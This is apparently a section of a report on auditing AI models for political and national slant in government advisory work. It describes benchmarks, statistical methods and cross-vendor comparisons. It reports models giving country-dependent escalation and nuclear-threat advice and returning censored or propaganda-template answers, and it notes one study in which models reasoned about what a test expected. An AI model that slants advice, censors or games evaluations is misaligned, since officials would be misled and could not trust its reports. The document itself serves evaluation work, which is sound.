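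Using roles helps to distinguish a constant lean from one that changes with the role, two faults that a single score would mix together. Suppose the model rates the case for strict regulation 0.3 points above the case against when no role is stated, 0.5 above for the left-wing minister and 0.4 below for the right-wing one. An audit without roles would report a modest lean towards regulation, while the right-wing minister's office would be getting a lean against it. If the lean were 0.3 in every role, the model would be slanted but consistent, and the agency could warn its staff about it.

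This kind of accommodation can be legitimate when an official asks for a speech in the minister's voice, but it is a fault when the task is to assess evidence, so the audit should score the two kinds of task separately. A few staff members with different political views should also grade a sample of the answers, without seeing the role or the side, to check whether the automated grader detects the same differences they do.

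## Slant in foreign-policy and policy-analysis tasks

Officials ask models what a minister should do, how risky a proposal is, or what a long bill is mainly about, but they rarely ask for political opinions. Researchers have tested several of these policy tasks since 2025, mostly by changing a country's name and comparing the answers.

### Advice on the use of force

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 expert-written scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention abroad, international cooperation and alliances. In one, a country declares a border treaty void and must either accept the existing border or move troops into the disputed area. The researchers replaced the placeholders "Actor A" and "Actor B" with real country names to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models, all now superseded.

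The models differed significantly from each other only on escalation. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained. Llama 3.1 8B chose force at a 26% higher rate than the larger 70B version, so an agency that moved to a smaller version to save money could get more aggressive advice. Recommendations also depended on the options offered. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but mostly chose to threaten force once that was an option.

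The models generally recommended less escalation and less intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. When scenarios offered two options, three of the seven models recommended force to the US and the UK more than half the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. Some scenarios applied to only some of these countries, which could have distorted the comparison, but the pattern was much the same in the scenarios shared by all five.

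It is hard to say whom this pattern favours. A model might more readily advise Washington to use force because it treats American motives as better, because American forces are stronger, or because its training data describe many American interventions. Whatever the reason, a British official would get more aggressive advice than a Chinese official with the same problem.

### Nuclear decisions with real states

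Several of the same researchers followed this with a larger test on newer models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios: 76 on nuclear escalation and 25 each on arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping others from acquiring them. The researchers varied the states and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

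The software shuffled the answer options before every run, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. On arms-control questions, which had two options, Llama 4 Maverick chose whichever came second 65% of the time. If "cooperate" had always come second, Llama would have looked far more cooperative than it was.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers. The table shows how the share choosing either nuclear option varied with the state the model was advising.

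| State advised | All eight models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.6% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 12.6% |
| China | 12.3% | 9.2% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| United Kingdom | 13.8% | 9.9% | 14.9% | 22.4% |
| France | 16.8% | 14.1% | 17.9% | 26.6% |
| Russia | 16.9% | 10.8% | 18.1% | 28.1% |
| Pakistan | 19.9% | 16.2% | 22.0% | 34.6% |
| North Korea | 31.1% | 13.8% | 30.2% | 55.0% |

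Recommendations for the United States were among the most aggressive in the 2025 test but the least likely to involve nuclear weapons in this study. Both the models and the options changed between the two studies, so an agency can't assume that a finding about one kind of decision applies to another.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers also added two sentences to some versions of a scenario, one saying that the state's survival was at stake and the other that some advisers favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, and had no significant effect on the other five models. Changing the state from the US to North Korea had a much larger effect, about 21 points on average.

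Like the political quizzes, this test uses fixed options, which can hide what a model would otherwise advise. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation every time.

### How far prompting shifts the advice

A few words in the system prompt can greatly change a model's foreign-policy advice. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a wargame in which a small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. With the ordinary prompt and a temperature of 1, the average score was 6.37.

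Elbaum and Panter then tried three additions, each under 50 words, to the prompt of about 1,800 words. The score fell by 8% when they added a summary of research on how conflicts escalate, by 28% when they asked the model to write private notes on balancing its goals against the risk of provoking others, and by 57% when they asked for notes on de-escalation. Lowering the temperature to nearly zero, without changing the wording, cut the score by 48%.

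The paper concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The evidence for that is thin, because the paper tested only one small model with ten runs per condition. It also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always gives way would get an excellent score. In addition, customers of the leading models can no longer change the temperature setting.

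Whoever writes the system prompt can strongly influence the advice. If 50 words can make a model much more cautious, a different 50 could probably make it more aggressive. This is another reason to run the audit through the tool that officials use.

### Ratings that depend on who supports a policy

Officials also ask models to rate proposals, and a country's name can affect the rating even if the country only supports the proposal. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate two technical proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared digital customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the supporter's name changed in the text. Each combination ran ten times, and the table averages the two proposals.

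| Model | Form of answer | US | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Score only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | Score and reason | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | Score only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | Score and reason | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Score only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Score and reason | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
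| DeepSeek Chat | Score only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Score and reason | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

DeepSeek looked even-handed when Chupilkin asked it only for a score. When the prompt also asked for a short reason, DeepSeek's rating for the Russian-backed proposals fell by 33 points, and Gemini became less harsh on both China and Russia. Officials often ask for reasons to make a recommendation easier to check, but the request can change the recommendation, so an audit should test prompts with and without it.

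Claude rated the customs platform only one point lower with Russian support than with American support, but it rated the proposal on cyber incidents about 29 points lower. Sharing details of cyberattacks with a Russian-backed system is a real security concern, so part of that gap may be sound judgement. Gemini's gap of 48.5 points on the customs platform is harder to explain. The test used only two proposals, so these results are weak evidence of how the models rate policies in general.

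### What a bill appears to be about

A model can also influence policy through what it includes in its analysis of a document. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same analytical checklist. One test document was a since-revoked Biden-era rule on which countries could get access to the most powerful American AI systems. ChatGPT and Claude identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits. Grok still treated it mainly as an export-control document, so an official who relied on Grok's analysis could have missed the oversight provisions.

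*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), the full study, covers five policy goals: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and economic resilience. The researchers drew on interviews with 24 experts to write a weighted scoring rubric for each goal. In the safety rubric, for example, testing requirements count for 25% and whistleblower protections for 10%. Six commercial models received identical rubrics and prompts and scored policy texts from 0 to 100 on every item. The texts came from a set of 91 exemplary laws and policy documents, which the study calls "model policies". The researchers used another 883 American documents to check the results.

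Grok put more than 70% of its analytical weight on a single goal per bill, and over a third of the time it put more than 80% there. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify several goals in a policy.

A narrow reading like this is a fault in an analysis, but it is slant only if it works against a particular side. If a model regularly overlooked civil-rights provisions while noticing provisions that help industry, its summaries would favour industry. The published results don't include a test for this.

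It is also unclear how evenly a good analysis should spread its attention. Carvão and colleagues compared the commercial models with their own reference method, which measures how closely passages resemble the rubric items in meaning. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, the reference scores ranged from 39 for economic resilience to 50 for antitrust. With scores this close, no goal can account for more than about 24% of the total. Grok gave the same law 100 for antitrust and zero for economic resilience. The reference scores may be too even, because similarity scores of this kind tend to bunch in the middle, as the researchers acknowledge. They claim only that their method follows the rubric more consistently than the commercial models do, not that it is better.

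Carvão and colleagues think the differences probably come from a combination of training data, fine-tuning, product design, system prompts and ordinary variation between runs. They add that an update could narrow or widen the gaps.

The researchers argue that finding the same pattern in both sets of documents rules out chance and sensitivity to the prompt. The match is good evidence against chance, but it provides little evidence about the prompt's effect because all the documents went through the same one. The full study leaves tests of other prompts to future work. Its chart for the 883 documents shows only GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 beside the reference method, so readers can't use it to check the finding about Grok.

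### A paired-prompt audit, worked through

An agency can run a similar test on its own questions without a reference method. In the following example, all the numbers are invented. A foreign ministry writes 400 scenarios in which a country has broken a trade agreement, and asks a model whether to recommend sanctions. It sends each scenario twice, once naming country A as the offender and once naming country B, and gets these results:

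| Model's recommendation | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Sanctions against either country | 150 |
| No sanctions against either country | 170 |
| Sanctions only if the offender is A | 52 |
| Sanctions only if the offender is B | 28 |

The model gave both countries the same treatment in 320 scenarios, and these say nothing about which country it favours. The evidence is in the 80 scenarios where the answers differed. If the country's name made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go against A or B, so the auditor would expect a split of about 40 to 40. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With *b* scenarios against A and *c* against B,

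χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (52 − 28)² / (52 + 28) = 576 / 80 = 7.2

If the model had no preference, a value of 7.2 or more would occur about 0.7% of the time (p ≈ 0.007). The auditor can reasonably conclude that the model recommends sanctions more often against country A.

Pairing the prompts makes the test much more sensitive because the test then compares the model's answers for A and B within each scenario, so it doesn't matter that some offences are far more serious than others. The model recommended sanctions in 202 scenarios for A and 178 for B. An auditor who treated those totals as coming from two unrelated sets of scenarios would get a p-value of about 0.09 and probably report no difference.

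### Repeated runs

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Testing each prompt only once is therefore a poor way to predict what officials will receive.

Suppose the ministry's model gives its usual answer to each scenario 90% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt would then differ 18% of the time, so 400 scenarios would produce about 72 disagreements even if the country stayed the same. Without the uneven split, the total of 80 would therefore be almost no evidence of slant.

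It is better to run each version ten times and compare the share of runs that recommend sanctions. In this example, that would reduce the random error in the average difference from about 2.1 percentage points to 0.7, if the country's name has the same effect in every scenario. The 8,000 answers would cost about $400 at GPT-6 Astra's price, assuming a thousand tokens each.

The auditor must not treat those 8,000 answers as 8,000 independent pieces of evidence. If the ten runs repeated the original results, the split would be 520 to 280 and McNemar's statistic would rise to 72, although the ministry had tested no new scenarios. Jensen and colleagues avoid this by calculating a rate for each scenario and then averaging those rates. To test significance, they shuffle the labels within scenarios 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the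 observed one.

Rewording a prompt can change an answer too, so auditors need to know how much change is normal. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on 5,600 pairs of prompts about invented violations of international law, swapping the attacker and the victim within each pair. Another model scored the inconsistency in each pair from 0 to 15. For comparison, they reworded only the opening sentence, which also produced substantial inconsistency. Swapping countries in conflict or political tension added 1.24 points to that level, compared with 0.57 for fictional countries or real ones with no recent conflict.

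Some of the unequal treatment came from rejecting the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22% of the pairs involving conflict or tension. An auditor who deleted such answers as unusable would miss one of the clearest differences in treatment.

### Testing many topics

If the ministry tests 20 topics separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm even when the model has no slant. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each topic would need a p-value below 0.0025.

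The Holm correction gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th with

0.05 / (m − i + 1)

The smallest of 20 p-values must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The auditor stops at the first p-value that fails and treats that result and the remaining ones as unproven.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can remove many apparent findings. Jensen and colleagues made 24 comparisons of their framing sentences. Thirteen had p-values below 0.05, but only six remained significant after the Holm correction. The ministry's p-value of 0.007 would also lose significance if it were the smallest of 20, but it would remain significant if the ministry had set out to test only the sanctions question. The ministry should therefore write down its main question before it sees any answers, and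 treat unexpected results on other topics as reasons for a new test with new scenarios.

### Significant and important

A small p-value shows that a difference is probably real, but not whether it is large enough to matter. In the ministry's audit, the model recommended sanctions against A in 50.5% of scenarios and against B in 44.5%, a gap of 6 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 10.3 points. If the ministry had set a limit of 5 points beforehand, it would know that a gap exists but not whether the gap exceeds the limit.

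A much larger audit could give the same p-value for a trivial gap. With 40,000 scenarios and 8,000 disagreements, a split of 4,120 to 3,880 also gives a McNemar statistic of 7.2, but the gap is only 0.6 points. A real example comes from the nuclear benchmark, where Gemini 3.1 Pro chose each of the five answer positions between 19.1% and 21.2% of the time, compared with 20% for an even spread. With nearly 30,000 answers, the p-value was about three in 100 million, yet the effect on the results was negligible.

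How much a gap matters also depends on the decision. A 1-point difference in how often a model recommends a trade mission is harmless, but the same difference for a nuclear strike would not be. The ministry should set a limit for each task with the people who use the answers.

### When countries really differ

Slant, as defined earlier, excludes differences that the facts justify, and countries differ in many ways that matter to policy. Pakistan's nuclear posture includes the threat of early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has a no-first-use policy. In the nuclear benchmark's "None of the above" check, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned that policy. A model that gave both countries identical advice would be ignoring this difference. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences they found between countries bias, because they lack the neutral reference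 point needed to do so.

Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, try to define an unbiased baseline for how models treat countries. They distinguish treating every country equally from portraying each country as it really behaves, and argue that the second is the better standard for international relations. In one test, they asked four small or older models to vote as each permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 draft resolutions that the council had not adopted. The voting record gives a clear standard for this test, and all four models overstated how much the United States, Britain and France had supported the drafts. An analyst who used these models to predict one of those countries' votes would therefore tend to overestimate its support.

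Their other standards are more debatable. In a second test, they told the models that a resolution had failed because of one country's veto and asked which country was responsible. The council had actually adopted every one of these resolutions, so Choi and colleagues count any accusation as bias against the country named. Three of the four models named Russia most often, and the fourth, GPT-4o mini, named the United States most often. But Russia has used its veto more than any other member, so a model that must name a country could reasonably guess Russia.

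The ministry can test whether a relevant fact explains a difference in ratings. Suppose a model rates a data-sharing agreement as riskier with country A than with country B and cites A's record of cyberattacks. The auditor can state in both prompts that the partner has such a record, or give the same record to a fictional country. If the gap disappears, the model was probably responding to the record. If it remains, the model is responding to something else about the name. The change in DeepSeek's ratings shows that the model's own explanation isn't enough evidence.

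Even a justified difference can mislead officials if they didn't ask for it. An official who wants to know whether a customs platform would work may get a score that already includes a deduction for its political backing, and may then make the same deduction again. Chupilkin points out that the model's output doesn't show how much weight the supporter was given. Asking for separate scores for the proposal and its backers would make at least some of that judgement visible.

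### Building tests from the office's own work

None of these benchmarks covers the questions that a particular office asks, so the office has to write its own. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) at Bundesdruckerei did something similar for the German public sector. They compared 39 models on summarising, answering questions and extracting topics, using ten German-language datasets. They built some of the datasets themselves to reflect administrative work, and kept those private because a public test may already be in a model's training data. No model came first on everything. *MÖVE* doesn't measure slant between countries, but an office could build a slant test in the same way.

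A foreign ministry could start with last year's requests for briefings and choose perhaps 200 that name a country, keeping the same mix of requests that officials send. Staff would remove confidential details and write a second version of each request with a different country. This won't work for some requests, because a question about sanctions on Iran makes little sense if Norway is substituted. For those, using a fictional country or naming a different supporter may work better.

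Before anyone sees the model's answers, country specialists should record which differences they expect and why. The ministry also needs a scoring rule for each kind of output. It can record the first option listed in a recommendation, the number in a risk rating, and each country's position in a ranking. Summaries take more work because someone has to list the source document's main points and check which ones the model kept. The ministry could then find out whether a model regularly leaves out the same side's arguments, which it can't learn from Carvão and colleagues' scores.

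The set should also include some pairs that differ only in wording, to measure ordinary inconsistency, and some with fictional countries. Keeping the questions private gives limited protection because the vendor receives every prompt when the ministry runs the test. The ministry should therefore hold back some scenarios for later audits and add new ones from each year's work.

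## Comparing one vendor's model with others

An auditor can put the same question to models from several companies and check whether one vendor's answers differ from the rest. This is useful for questions that paired prompts can't test, such as those about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, where no other country can be substituted for China. Nobody has to agree on a neutral answer, because the auditor compares the models with each other.

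An auditor who tests only one vendor's model can easily mistake ordinary safety refusals for political censorship. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose weights anyone can download, starting with a published set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. R1 declined a substantial share of them, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83%, because many of the prompts asked for something harmful.

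### What the comparison assumes

Suppose one vendor's model answers questions about a subject differently from seven others. An auditor who concludes that the vendor's own choices slanted those answers is relying on four premises:

1. The baseline models are independent of one another and of the target.
2. They do not share the target's slant.
3. The target deviates only on the subject in question.
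4. Ordinary differences between models, such as style or general caution, do not explain the deviation.

Even if all four hold, the auditor has evidence of slant but not of steering.

A control topic helps distinguish censorship of one subject from general caution about politics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with harmless political requests and with requests involving claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 was cautious about politics in general, complying with only 70% of the harmless requests but 83% of the China-critical ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests but only 18% of the China-critical ones, so its caution was specific to China.

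### Scoring how far a model stands apart

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) turns this reasoning into a statistical test. The auditor picks a target model, perhaps because users have reported odd answers, and a domain in which its vendor might have an interest. The baseline models should come from different developers and have different designs, and they must answer the same questions as the target under the same conditions. The auditor uses the baselines to learn how much models normally differ, and doesn't assume that the baselines are unbiased.

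The pool had eight members: Command R+, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Jamba 1.5 Large, Mistral Large, Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's chatbot, and two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one on DeepSeek's service and one on AWS, Amazon's cloud. When one is the target, the other seven are its baselines. GPT-4o wrote the questions and was told to make them likely to provoke censorship or bias, so the results don't measure how often ordinary users would get a slanted answer.

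One of the two scores uses an embedding model, which turns each answer into a long list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists is zero when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. For question *i*, with *K* models in the pool, the score of model *M* is its average distance from the others:

δᵢ(M) = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ dist(eᵢ(M), eᵢ(Mₖ))

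Here eᵢ(M) is the embedding of the model's answer, and the sum runs over all the other models. The deviation score D(M) is the average of δᵢ(M) over all the questions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target's answer is 0.06 from each of three baselines and that the baselines are 0.02 from one another. The target scores 0.06. Each baseline would score (0.06 + 0.02 + 0.02)/3, or 0.033, because the outlier pulls up everyone's average. Arbabi and Kerschbaum therefore leave the target out when they calculate the baselines' figure, which gives 0.02. Welch's t-test then checks whether the gap is larger than chance would explain:

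t = (D_target − D_baselines) / √(s²_target/N + s²_baselines/N)

where *N* is the number of questions and s² is the variance of the scores across them.

Embedding distance can show that an answer is different but not in what way. For the other score, a judge model therefore rates every answer on a scale that runs, in its longest version, from 1 for a neutral and factual answer to 10 for full censorship. The deviation on question *i* is

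dᵢ = sᵢ(target) − median of the baselines' ratings

If the target scores 8 and the baselines score 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the baseline median is 2 and the deviation is 8 − 2 = 6. The overall score is the median of the deviations dᵢ across all questions. Arbabi and Kerschbaum use medians because the step from 2 to 3 on such a scale needn't mean the same as the step from 8 to 9. To test significance, they redraw the questions at random 20,000 times, with repeats allowed, and count how often the target's lead over the baselines disappears.

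The median can miss a selective slant. If a vendor slanted 40 of 100 answers and the other 60 matched the baselines, the median deviation would be zero. The embedding score would still rise because it is a mean.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's chatbot

Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China, 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States, and 50 about Meta. The judge columns show how many points higher each model scored than the baselines on the ten-point scale.

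| Questions | Model and host | Embedding score | p-value | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's service | 0.0561 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| China | DeepSeek-R1, AWS | 0.0286 | 0.999 | −0.5 | 0 |
| US | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's service | 0.0296 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| US | DeepSeek-R1, AWS | 0.0274 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | Meta's chatbot | 0.0520 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.75 | 2.5 |
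| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, AWS | 0.0303 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

On questions about China, DeepSeek's own service scored about two and a half times as high as its baselines. The same model on AWS did not stand out, and neither copy stood out on questions about American subjects. Meta's chatbot deviated on questions about Meta, while the open version of Llama 4 did not. The conclusions were the same with three other embedding models.

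DeepSeek's service exceeded its baselines by 0.0334 on China and by 0.0018 on the United States. The difference between these gaps is more convincing evidence of a domain-specific slant than the p-value of 0.08 on American questions, which is weaker support than it looks because a paired test might have found the small American gap significant.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum then tested each of the eight models as the target. If the pool is sound, the tests should flag no model other than the one under suspicion. This held for the China and Meta questions, but on the American questions the embedding test flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸) and Meta's chatbot (p = 0.0002). These p-values are too small for chance to be a good explanation, even across 24 tests. However, neither judge found any evasion or propaganda in the two models' answers, so the difference was probably one of style.

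The chatbot exceeded its baselines by 0.0248 on questions about Meta and by 0.0063 on questions about American politics, so perhaps a quarter of the Meta gap reflects how the chatbot usually answers. This weakens the Meta result a little. Asking the same questions about Google or Amazon would have been a better control, because it would have shown whether the answers are guarded about Meta or about large companies in general.

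In a separate check, Arbabi and Kerschbaum planted a slant themselves by fine-tuning the small model Llama 3.1 8B on four mixtures of answers about China. DeepSeek's service supplied 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the rest. Deviation rose with DeepSeek's share, and some was detectable after a single pass through the training data. This is good evidence that the scores track the amount of slant. However, the planted slant was conspicuous evasion, and a vendor that only reordered the options in a briefing might be much harder to detect.

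### One model on two hosts

Comparing the same DeepSeek model on DeepSeek's own service and on AWS gives stronger evidence than comparing models from different vendors. The two copies share their training data, design and fine-tuning, so any difference between them must come from the deployment, meaning everything in the served configuration except the weights. A different setting could make one copy wordier, but it is unlikely to do so only on questions about China.

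This reasoning fails if the hosts run different versions. In May 2025, DeepSeek released an updated R1, R1-0528, which gave more template answers on sensitive subjects than the original, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025). An auditor who compared the new version on one host with the old one on another would wrongly attribute differences caused by the weights to the deployment. Meta's chatbot has a similar weakness as a test case, because it is a consumer product and nobody outside Meta can confirm that it runs exactly the published Llama 4.

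Finding no slant on the second host also doesn't show that the weights are free of it. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 censors answers even when run privately, without DeepSeek's service. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors but three Western models do not treat as unsafe. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes independent groups that reduced R1's political refusals by fine-tuning it or editing its weights, which would have had no effect if only DeepSeek's service had been censoring the answers.

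The two findings are compatible. Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 censored, so their collection shows that the behaviour is in the weights but not how common it is. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's 100 questions may have triggered it only occasionally on AWS. The host may also affect how often it occurs. R1 skipped its usual reasoning whenever it gave a censored answer, so a host that makes the model reason first might get fewer censored answers.

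In that collection, 2.7% of the censored answers were refusals and the other 97.3% were template statements in China's favour. An audit that counts only refusals would record those statements as normal answers.

In a few cases, the vendor's error messages make it possible to distinguish the filter's effect from the model's. *InfoOps Bench* reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, blocked 55 of 200 China-critical prompts at its API with a content-filter error. Compliance was 64 percentage points lower for China-critical requests than for harmless ones. The blocked prompts account for at most 27.5 of those points, so most of the gap came from the answers that Moonshot's service did return.

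A buyer needs to know whether a slant comes from the model's weights or from a filter on the vendor's service, because only a slant in the weights remains when the model is hosted elsewhere. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a test of ten models, found Chinese models more likely to refuse a request when the activity took place in China than when it took place in a foreign or fictional country. Open-weight models showed this gap too. An agency can test GPT, Claude or Gemini through different cloud companies and compare each model's answers across hosts, which may reveal something that one of the hosts added. If every host also applies the developer's filters, this comparison can't separate their effects from those of the weights.

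### Related models and shared slants

Independence is the least secure of the four premises. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement probably reflects wrong options that would tempt anyone. But the overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer have no publicly known connection, but when both were wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time.

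Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For *n* equally correlated sources, the number of independent sources that would be worth as much is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

The figure of 0.77 exaggerates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes. But even at a correlation of 0.3, three models would provide less evidence than two independent ones.

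Using related models as baselines can cause both false alarms and missed slant. If most of the baseline models descend from one model, their answers will be similar, and an unrelated target will stand out even if it isn't slanted. If the target descends from that model too, the comparison won't reveal any slant they share. Adding models from another country may help less than expected. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which would make some Chinese models partial descendants of American models in the same pool.

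Comparing models cannot reveal a slant that all of them share. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A deviation test would have shown little difference between them. The error was detectable only because the outcomes were known, so an agency should include questions with checkable answers wherever its work allows.

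Political slants can spread across vendors through training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That was 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. After they trained Llama 2 13B further on as few as 6,400 such documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

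Commercial models showed the same pattern. Human raters compared Chinese-language and English answers without knowing which was which, and found the Chinese one more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models answering in a country's own language were more favourable to its government where the press was less free. The cross-country result is only a correlation, but the training experiment makes the explanation plausible. This slant can arise without any vendor intending it, so American models may have it too. An audit in Chinese that compares a vendor's model only with American ones would treat whatever slant they share as normal.

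### Measurements of Chinese state narratives

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported that three DeepSeek models had echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American reference models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. A model can therefore be part of a fourfold difference like this one and still rarely repeat these narratives in English.

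In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Party talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since it measured 12% for DeepSeek V3.1, so the two figures aren't comparable and don't show that Kimi is twice as slanted.

CAISI's reports from 2026 contain no such scores, so there is no government evidence on this point for the newest models. CAISI (2026) covered the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered capabilities, security and safeguards, and its study of Kimi K3, conducted jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute, covered only hacking. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, nevertheless describes CAISI's five reports on Chinese models as finding "deep ideological alignment" with the Party.

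CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, and it warns that results from the vendor's API may differ. A narrative test run on downloaded weights would miss a filter like Moonshot's.

CAISI's method also differs from Arbabi and Kerschbaum's in that it uses a fixed list of Party talking points as its standard and looks for slant in only one direction. A model that repeated US government talking points would get a perfect score. A German or Brazilian ministry would need a second list, of American narratives, before it could use such scores to choose between vendors.

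*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) compared 25 models and found that the national groups overlap in how favourable they are to China. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 and the American Laguna S 2.1 rank among the Chinese models, while the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash plainly answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, though the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Telling a Chinese model that a company in the United States had deployed it generally made it less favourable to China. Forcing yes-or-no answers changed some results substantially and made models more likely to reason about what the test expected. These effects are another reason to audit models under an office's real working conditions, including its language.

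### Choosing baselines and judges

Arbabi and Kerschbaum's baselines were mostly Western, and they acknowledge that Asian ones could give different results. The distance between two models is the same in either direction, so if Claude were compared with seven Chinese services that had similar filters, Claude might be the outlier on Tiananmen. Their pool of eight entries came from only six developers, with two each from DeepSeek and Meta. A better pool would have one entry per developer, with developers from several countries. The auditor would then repeat the comparison with each country's models left out in turn and report those results too. If the target stands out only against American baselines, the auditor should state that in the report.

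Testing each baseline as the target in turn can expose a bad one. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that selective refusals on Chinese political subjects were concentrated in Chinese models, but Amazon's Nova also showed a gap of 38 percentage points. An American model is therefore not necessarily a clean baseline. The study's first screen, with a sample of only eight, had wrongly suggested that the problem was widespread among non-Chinese developers. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that even if every baseline passes this check, the pool can still be biased as a whole.

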